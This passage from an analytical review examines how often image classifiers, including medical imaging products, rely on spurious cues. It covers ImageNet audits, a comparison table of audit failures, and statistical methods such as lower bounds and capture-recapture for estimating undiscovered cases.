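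The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features (14%) to be spurious, and 93 of the 232 categories (40%) had at least one. Singla and Feizi also added noise to parts of the pictures, and four standard networks lost about as much accuracy when the noise covered the spurious areas as when it covered the object.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) used a stricter rule, calling a cue harmful only if it could trigger the category when no such object was in the picture. Networks labelled pictures of bird feeders "hummingbird" even when the only animals on them were bees. They also labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala".

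To find such cues, the researchers had a network generate pictures of what it had learned about each category. One of them spent about 45 seconds per category inspecting ten candidates, and a second person checked the results. They agreed on 322 harmful cues in 233 of the 1,000 categories (23%). Neuhaus and colleagues report that Singla and Feizi's approach found 630 cues in 357 categories (36%) when extended to all of ImageNet. The two searches used different networks and inspected different numbers of features, so the stricter rule explains only part of the gap.

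Neuhaus and colleagues then collected 75 real photographs for each of 100 harmful cues, all showing the cue without the object. They measured how well a model ranked pictures of the actual object above these photographs. A model that ignored the cues would have an AUC of 1.0. The network ConvNeXt-L averaged 0.803 when trained on ImageNet alone and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version with more categories. More varied training data therefore seems to reduce the problem without removing it. But the test is harder than ordinary use, because the researchers kept only photographs that had fooled at least two of four classifiers.

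These results also show that the failure rate depends heavily on whether one counts categories or models. Fewer than a quarter of the categories had a harmful cue, but all 14 models in the main comparison scored below 1.0. A product that recognises one disease is closer to a single category, while one that reports a hundred findings is closer to a whole model, since one bad finding is enough to count the product as a failure.

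### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Spurious cues are widespread partly because images contain so much information unrelated to the task. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) demonstrated this with knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project. They trained networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which a knee cannot reveal. The networks still did better than chance. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate.

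The networks could use differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t*. If 80% of patients at one clinic avoid refried beans but only 50% do at another, and each clinic supplies half of the X-rays, a network that recognises only the clinic would have an AUC of about 0.66 for predicting who avoids the beans.

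Hill and colleagues tried to remove such cues, with little success. When they prevented a network from using one, it learned another that it had previously ignored. A network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Any audit that tests a single cue may therefore miss others. A developer who removes chest drains from the training images, for example, may end up with a model that relies on the scanner instead. The study cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for diagnostic models, because the researchers chose predictions with no medical basis, which left the networks only spurious cues to learn from.

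### How the shares compare

Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues concluded that most medical imaging studies include no test for shortcuts. This is a judgment about the wider field, not a measured share, because the 37 papers they analysed in detail were about ways to detect or correct shortcuts. For COVID-19, Roberts and colleagues found that 30 of the 37 deep-learning papers they reviewed (81%) included no analysis of how robust or sensitive the model was.

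Researchers tend to test models and datasets that they already suspect, which raises the published share of models that fail. But most tests cover only a few cues, so a model that passes may still rely on a spurious cue that wasn't tested.

The table below also includes the five skin-cancer classifiers, the pretrained pathology models and the nine damage-mapping models, seven of which have results for moved buildings. Averaging the rows would be meaningless because they count different things under different rules. Only the skin-cancer audit is known to have included marketed products, and these were two phone apps.

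| Study and what it tested | Number tested | What counted as failure | Failed | Marketed products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, radiology algorithms | 86 | Any loss in an external test | 70 (81%) | Not stated |
| Yu and colleagues, the same algorithms | 86 | Loss of 0.10 or more | 21 (24%) | Not stated |
| Roberts and colleagues, COVID-19 papers | 61 | High risk of bias in at least one area | 54 (89%) | No |
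| Cooke and colleagues, chest X-ray models | 4 | An added disease changes the scores for others | 4 (100%) | No |
| DeGrave and colleagues, skin-cancer classifiers | 5 | Response to skin texture, colour balance or lighting | 4 (80%) | Yes, two of the five; one failed |
| Grisi and colleagues, pathology encoders | 20 | Median margin below 0 | 0 to 7 (0% to 35%), depending on the images | No |
| Guo and colleagues, damage-mapping models | 7 | Most moved buildings take on their new neighbours' rating | 7 (100%) | No, but responders have used competition entries |
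| Dalal and colleagues, plant picture collections | 8 | Small squares beat chance | 6 (75%) | No, datasets |
| Dalal and colleagues, the top four collections | 4 | All four networks beat chance with equal numbers per category | 1 (25%) | No, datasets |
| Singla and Feizi, ImageNet categories | 232 | At least one spurious feature | 93 (40%) | No, dataset |
| Neuhaus and colleagues, ImageNet categories | 1,000 | At least one cue that triggers the category alone | 233 (23%) | No, dataset |

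## How many undiscovered cases do the known ones imply?

A short list of known cases could mean that few deployed systems rely on spurious cues, or that few people have looked. The number of known cases is the product of four quantities:

$$K = N \times p \times a \times s.$$

Here $K$ is the number of deployed systems known to rely on a spurious cue, $N$ is the number deployed, and $p$ is the base rate. $a$ is the share that someone has audited, meaning tested for reliance on spurious cues, and $s$ is the chance that an audit finds a cue when the system relies on one.

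In a hypothetical market of 1,000 products, three are known to rely on a spurious cue, and audits catch 60% of the products they examine that rely on one. If researchers have audited 5% of the market, or 50 products, the estimated base rate is 3 / (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.6) = 10%. If they have audited only 1%, the estimate is 50%.

| Share of products audited | Implied base rate | Undiscovered cases |
|---|---|---|
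| 66% | 0.8% | 5 |
| 20% | 2.5% | 22 |
| 5% | 10% | 97 |
| 1% | 50% | 497 |
| 0.5% | 100% | 997 |

All of these inputs are assumptions. Chance adds uncertainty too, because three finds is a small number. The 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 2% to 28% if the three finds came from 50 audits, and from 11% to 100% if they came from 10.

### Which inputs evidence can narrow

The number of products is the easiest input to establish, at least in medicine. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) counted 173 products from 90 companies in March 2023, using the Health AI Register, a public list of radiology software with the European CE mark. The count left out some types, such as suites that perform many tasks. The register covers products that are still available. Of the 100 products in a 2020 count, 13 had since been discontinued or had disappeared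 from the register. If some of them disappeared because they worked badly, a base rate measured on the remaining products would be too low for all products ever sold.

The share of products audited is much harder to estimate. Antonissen and colleagues found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of the 173 products, so at most 66% have had a published, peer-reviewed audit. The true share is probably far lower, since most studies in medical imaging do not test for shortcuts. Of the 421 papers added since the 2020 count, 45% were independent of the vendor and 34% used images from more than one manufacturer's scanners. A study with images from a single manufacturer cannot show whether a product responds to the make of the scanner. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection* found independent peer-reviewed papers for only 7 of 21 products that detect broken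 bones.

Older products are also more likely to have a paper about them. Of the 85 radiology products already in the 2020 count, 81% had one by 2023, compared with only about half of the 88 newer products, judging from the overall figures. An audit share measured on established products would therefore be too high for recent ones.

In the imagined market, if the share audited is at most 66%, the base rate is at least 0.8%. The share audited must be at least 0.5%, but only because the base rate can't exceed 100%. The published evidence on the share audited therefore rules out almost nothing.

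Researchers can measure the chance of detection by planting cues and counting how many an audit finds. That chance depends on the cue. The contrast and sharpness detectors that Zhang and colleagues built were perfect at finding the cues they had trained on, but they were not designed to find others, such as a chest drain. The explanation methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested were little help to people who did not know what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* reports that explanations carry significant information about unknown cues, but often in a form that human users can't see, so software that analyzes the explanations might find more of them than people do.

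The two searches of ImageNet provide a rare estimate, without planted cues, of the share of spurious cues a search catches. Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed a harmful cue in each of 100 categories. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) had already extended the earlier search to every category. That search found nothing spurious in 46 of those 100, so it caught at most 54% of the confirmed cues. It may have caught fewer, because it may have found different cues in the other 54 categories.

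This is close to the 60% assumed above, but the two groups examined different networks, so the earlier search may have missed some cues because its network did not use them. That cannot explain at least three of the misses, because the earlier network also relied on the cues for "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala". Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that their 100 categories could favour cues that only their method finds, which would make the earlier search look worse than it was. On the other hand, most people who test a commercial product lack the full access to the network that both groups had.

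### Lower bounds from audited samples

A different approach needs no estimate of the share audited. It starts from the systems that researchers did test and asks how low the base rate could be, given how many failed. If the base rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen systems all fail is $p^n$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

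All five classifiers in the skin-cancer audit responded to darker skin around the lesion, which gives a lower bound of 55%. For all seven damage-mapping models with relocation results, predictions mostly matched the new neighbours, which gives a lower bound of 65%. Taken at face value, these bounds imply that more than half of all such systems rely on spurious cues.

The formula assumes a random sample of systems, each of which passed or failed independently of the others. The seven damage-mapping models were all trained on xBD, whose buildings mostly resemble their neighbours. If the dataset alone determined whether a model used the shortcut, testing seven models would be no more informative than testing one, for which the bound is 5%.

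The truth probably lies between 5% and 65%. A common correction replaces $n$ with an effective number of systems,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how strongly the results of two models go together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With seven models and $\rho = 0.5$, the effective number is 1.75 and the bound falls to 18%. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for these models. It isn't always 1, since the two horse classifiers learned from the same photographs and only one of them relied on the watermark.

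The formula also fails when researchers choose systems that already look suspicious. Suppose that 20% of products rely on a spurious cue, but researchers pick five from a group that had already shown odd results, where 90% do. There is a 59% chance that all five rely on one, in which case the researchers would report a lower bound of 55%, nearly three times the true rate. Epidemiologists know this problem. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) notes that existing surveillance typically favours people at high risk and is likely to use an error-prone test.

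The skin-cancer audit chose its classifiers largely by availability, since several developers declined to share their models. It did not select for models that looked suspicious. Relying on available models may bias the sample, but it is unclear in which direction. Developers who refuse may have more to hide, but a free phone app may also have had less testing than a hospital product.

Only two of the five classifiers were marketed products, and one of them responded to skin texture or colour. One failure in two gives a lower bound of 2.5% on the failure rate, so this audit provides very little evidence about products in general.

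The same reasoning gives an upper bound when no system fails. No one has demonstrated a learned shortcut in a marketed radiology product. Suppose researchers had randomly audited nine of the 173 products on the European list, about 5%, and found nothing. With a 60% chance of detection, the highest base rate compatible with that result solves

$$(1-0.6\,p)^9 = 0.05,$$

which gives 47%. So even nine clean audits would leave room for nearly half of the products to rely on a spurious cue.

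### Estimating the cues that two audits both missed

An audit of one product can also miss some of that product's cues. Capture–recapture, a method from wildlife counts, can estimate how many. A biologist catches 50 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Later the biologist catches 40 fish and finds marks on 10. Since a quarter of the second catch is marked, the 50 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the lake's population, or about 200 fish in total.

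Software engineers adapted the method to estimate how many faults remain in a document after several people have inspected it. Each inspector's list of faults counts as one catch. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains that if most faults appear on only one list, many more probably remain, and that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. Few AI products have had even two independent audits. The estimates are also difficult to check. The researchers who introduced the method to software inspection applied it to 13 review sessions, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), but the true number of faults was unknown.

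For two audits, the usual formula is Chapman's. If the first team finds $n_1$ cues, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ cues are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat{C} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1.$$

Suppose two teams audit the same chest X-ray product. One finds eight cues, the other finds six, and four cues appear on both lists. The estimated total is 9 × 7 / 5 − 1 = 11.6. The teams found ten different cues between them, so they probably missed one or two. If they had only one cue in common, the estimated total would be 9 × 7 / 2 − 1 = 30.5. They would have found 13 different cues and missed about 17.

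The second estimate is also much less certain. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, give the standard formula for its variance:

$$\widehat{\text{Var}}(\hat{C}) = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)(n_1-m)(n_2-m)}{(m+1)^2(m+2)}.$$

The standard error is about 1.8 cues with an overlap of four and 13.6 with an overlap of one. The method is therefore least precise when many cues remain hidden.

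#### What independence requires

Chapman's formula works only if a cue found in one audit is no more or less likely than any other cue to be found in the second. Keeping the teams apart does not guarantee this, because some cues are easier to find than others. Suppose a product has 20 cues. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each of ten visible ones, such as drains and text, and a 5% chance of finding each of ten diffuse ones, such as sharpness. On average, each team will find eight or nine cues, and about six will be on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of about 11 cues instead of 20, because the teams' large overlap on the visible cues makes the search look nearly complete.

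The estimate can also be too high. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) discusses lists that cover different parts of a population, such as one that mostly records people in region A and another that mostly records people in region B. If one team of auditors tests only for scanner effects and another only for objects in the picture, they will find almost none of the same cues, and the formula will greatly overestimate the number of hidden cues.

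Two lists can't reveal whether either problem is present. In the example with four shared cues, four were only on the first list and two only on the second. Let $\theta$ be the odds that the second team finds a cue the first team found, divided by the odds that it finds a cue the first team missed. Ignoring Chapman's small-sample correction, the number that both missed is

$$\theta \times \frac{4 \times 2}{4} = 2\theta.$$

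The audits missed two cues if they are independent ($\theta = 1$) and ten if $\theta = 5$. Both values fit the two lists equally well, so any estimate depends on an assumed $\theta$. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) conclude that researchers who cannot justify such an assumption from what they know about the data should not publish an estimate.

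Published audits of AI systems rarely meet this condition. Researchers read each other's papers, so once one group reports a cue, the next group tests for it, as happened with chest drains. Different groups also seldom test the same version of the same product. The ink and scale-bar studies of Moleanalyzer pro came from one group, which tested one suspected cue at a time. Even with two suitable audits, someone would have to decide which findings match. If one team reports a response to "pink tint" and the other a response to "lighting", counting these as the same cue gives a lower estimate than counting them as two.

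The two ImageNet searches come closest to a real example. If the earlier search found 54% of all affected categories, the 357 it found imply a total of roughly 660 out of 1,000. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for cues strong enough to trigger a category alone. Strong cues are probably easier to find, so the earlier search may have found less than 54% of the weaker ones, which would put the total above 660. If some of the earlier search's apparent misses were really differences between the two networks, the total would be lower.

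### What a random audit would add

A random sample removes most of these difficulties. Doerfler and colleagues study adding a random sample, which they call an anchor stream, to records that were not collected at random. In their main case, the existing records contain only positive results. Published reports of shortcuts are similar, because an outsider can't distinguish an untested product from one that passed an unpublished test.

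For a market of $N$ products with $K$ known cases, take a random sample and set aside any known cases in it. If $n$ products remain and $r$ of them rely on a spurious cue, the estimated total is

$$\hat{R} = K + \frac{r}{n}\,(N-K).$$

The three published cases can be unrepresentative without biasing the estimate, because each is counted once and only a random sample is used to estimate the rate among the remaining products. Suppose researchers audit 100 products chosen at random from the other 997 in the imagined market and find that 12 rely on a spurious cue. The estimate is then 3 + 0.12 × 997 ≈ 123 products, with a 95% interval of roughly 62 to 183.

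This formula assumes that the audits make no mistakes. If they catch only 60% of the products that rely on a cue, the 12 cases found imply 20 in the sample and about 202 in the market. Even with a random sample, someone still has to measure how accurate the audits are. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) deals with a closely related problem in quality control, estimating the defect rate and the inspectors' detection rate together.

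*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the random sample only after voluntary testing has closed, so that being selected cannot affect whether someone volunteers. For AI products, researchers would fix the list of published cases before drawing the sample. Otherwise, news that a product was in the sample might prompt other groups to test it or its maker to change it.

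Even a random audit of just 20 products would help distinguish a base rate of 10% from one of 50%. Researchers would expect to find about one case at the lower rate and six at the higher. Suppose they concluded that the rate was 50% whenever they found four or more cases, and 10% otherwise. They would be wrong about 3% of the time if the true rate were 10%, and 11% of the time if it were 50%.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how often deployed image-reading systems rely on spurious cues. The audits that found the known cases did not sample systems at random from a list of products. Researchers could draw a random sample of medical products from existing lists, such as the Health AI Register and the FDA's list of AI devices, but getting access to the products would be harder.

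### Why the true number could be higher or lower

Many shortcuts probably remain undiscovered, because few people look for them and the methods detect some kinds much more reliably than others. About half of the known cues are visible, meaning a viewer can point to them, and the rest are diffuse. Suppose audits catch 80% of visible cues but only 20% of diffuse ones. A list of eight visible and eight diffuse cues would then imply that the audited systems had 10 visible cues and 40 diffuse ones, making diffuse cues four times as common despite the even split among known cases. The list is also too short because of right truncation, which leaves out cues that take a long time to discover.

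Published shortcuts could also exaggerate the problem. A researcher who tests a product for reliance on chest drains and finds none may not write up the result, because it makes a less interesting paper. If the 50 known audits in the imagined market are only a third of those carried out, and the other 100 found nothing, the implied base rate is 3.3% instead of 10%. It would also be about 3.3% if there were no unpublished audits but researchers had picked products that were three times as likely as average to rely on a cue.

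There is good evidence that radiology journals prefer positive results. *NEgatiVE results in Radiomics research (NEVER)* (Kocak, Bulut and colleagues, 2023) examined a random sample of 149 papers from leading radiology journals on radiomics, which predicts diagnoses or outcomes from measurements that software extracts from scans. Only one paper reported a negative result. Journals also reject papers that merely confirm an earlier finding, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology's reproducibility problem is bigger than open access*.

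This bias does not clearly favour either side, however. It could favour papers that find a model relies on a shortcut, but also papers that find a new diagnostic tool works, so a hospital that finds a product unreliable may never publish. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, warns that failed evaluations of commercial systems in particular may remain unpublished. The sample of 149 papers is evidence of the bias towards tools that work, which hides faults. The bias towards finding shortcuts is plausible but unmeasured. Zhang and colleagues did publish clean results for three COVID-19 collections, but alongside a positive finding for a fourth.

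Registered reports would partly remedy both kinds of bias. In this format, a journal reviews the planned methods and commits to publishing before anyone knows the results. AuntMinnieEurope reports that radiology has not widely adopted the format.

The known cases may also exaggerate the problem because most involve research models. Deployed products may well rely on spurious cues less often, but nobody has measured how much less.

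The last argument is that slight reliance may do little harm. In *SpurBreast* (2025), researchers trained networks on breast MRI scans with correlations they had added on purpose. When the cue was ethnicity, menopause status or type of surgery, accuracy on new images fell somewhat but stayed above 70%. Stronger cues caused a sharp fall. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) varied how often a cue accompanied the answer in training, then tested the models on images where the link was reversed. Reliance grew with the strength of the link. On a set of artificial digits, methods for suppressing the shortcut did not help substantially until the cue accompanied the answer more than 85% of the time. On chest X-rays, where the cue was the patient's sex, the methods already performed differently at weaker correlations.

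Some reliance can even help, because context is sometimes evidence. Singla and colleagues give the example of a flame whose glare hides the matchstick.

### How the threshold changes the estimate

Raising the threshold for what counts as reliance lowers the base rate. It also reduces the number of known cases and raises the chance that a case is detected, since strong reliance is easier to find. The table uses the same imagined market with 50 audited products. Reliance here is the share of images on which a product changes its answer when a tester adds the cue. The values in the first three columns are invented.

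| Share of images that must switch | Known cases | Chance of detection | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1 | 0.9 | 2% |
| 50% | 3 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 10% | 6 | 0.3 | 40% |

Lowering the threshold from 85% to 10% multiplies the number of known cases by six but the implied base rate by eighteen, because audits miss more of the weaker cases.

The results of real audits also depend on what counts as a failure. If any response to darker surrounding skin counts, all five classifiers in the skin-cancer audit fail, and the lower bound on the failure rate is 55%. If only responses to texture, colour balance or lighting count, four fail and the bound is 34%. For the pretrained pathology models, the share that fails ranges from none to all, depending on the measure.

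The threshold even affects whether Moleanalyzer pro, the best-documented marketed product, counts as reliant. In the Heidelberg group's ink test, its network did not flag 91 of 130 lesions without ink, but flagged at least 42 of those 91 (46%) after ink was added. That falls between Adebayo and colleagues' cut-offs of 10% for a normal model and 85% for a reliant one. With the worst scale bar, the network flagged at least 94 of 97 previously unflagged lesions (97%), so by that test the product clearly counts as reliant. But two of the other five bars made no significant difference to how many harmless moles it flagged, so an auditor who tested only those two would have passed it.
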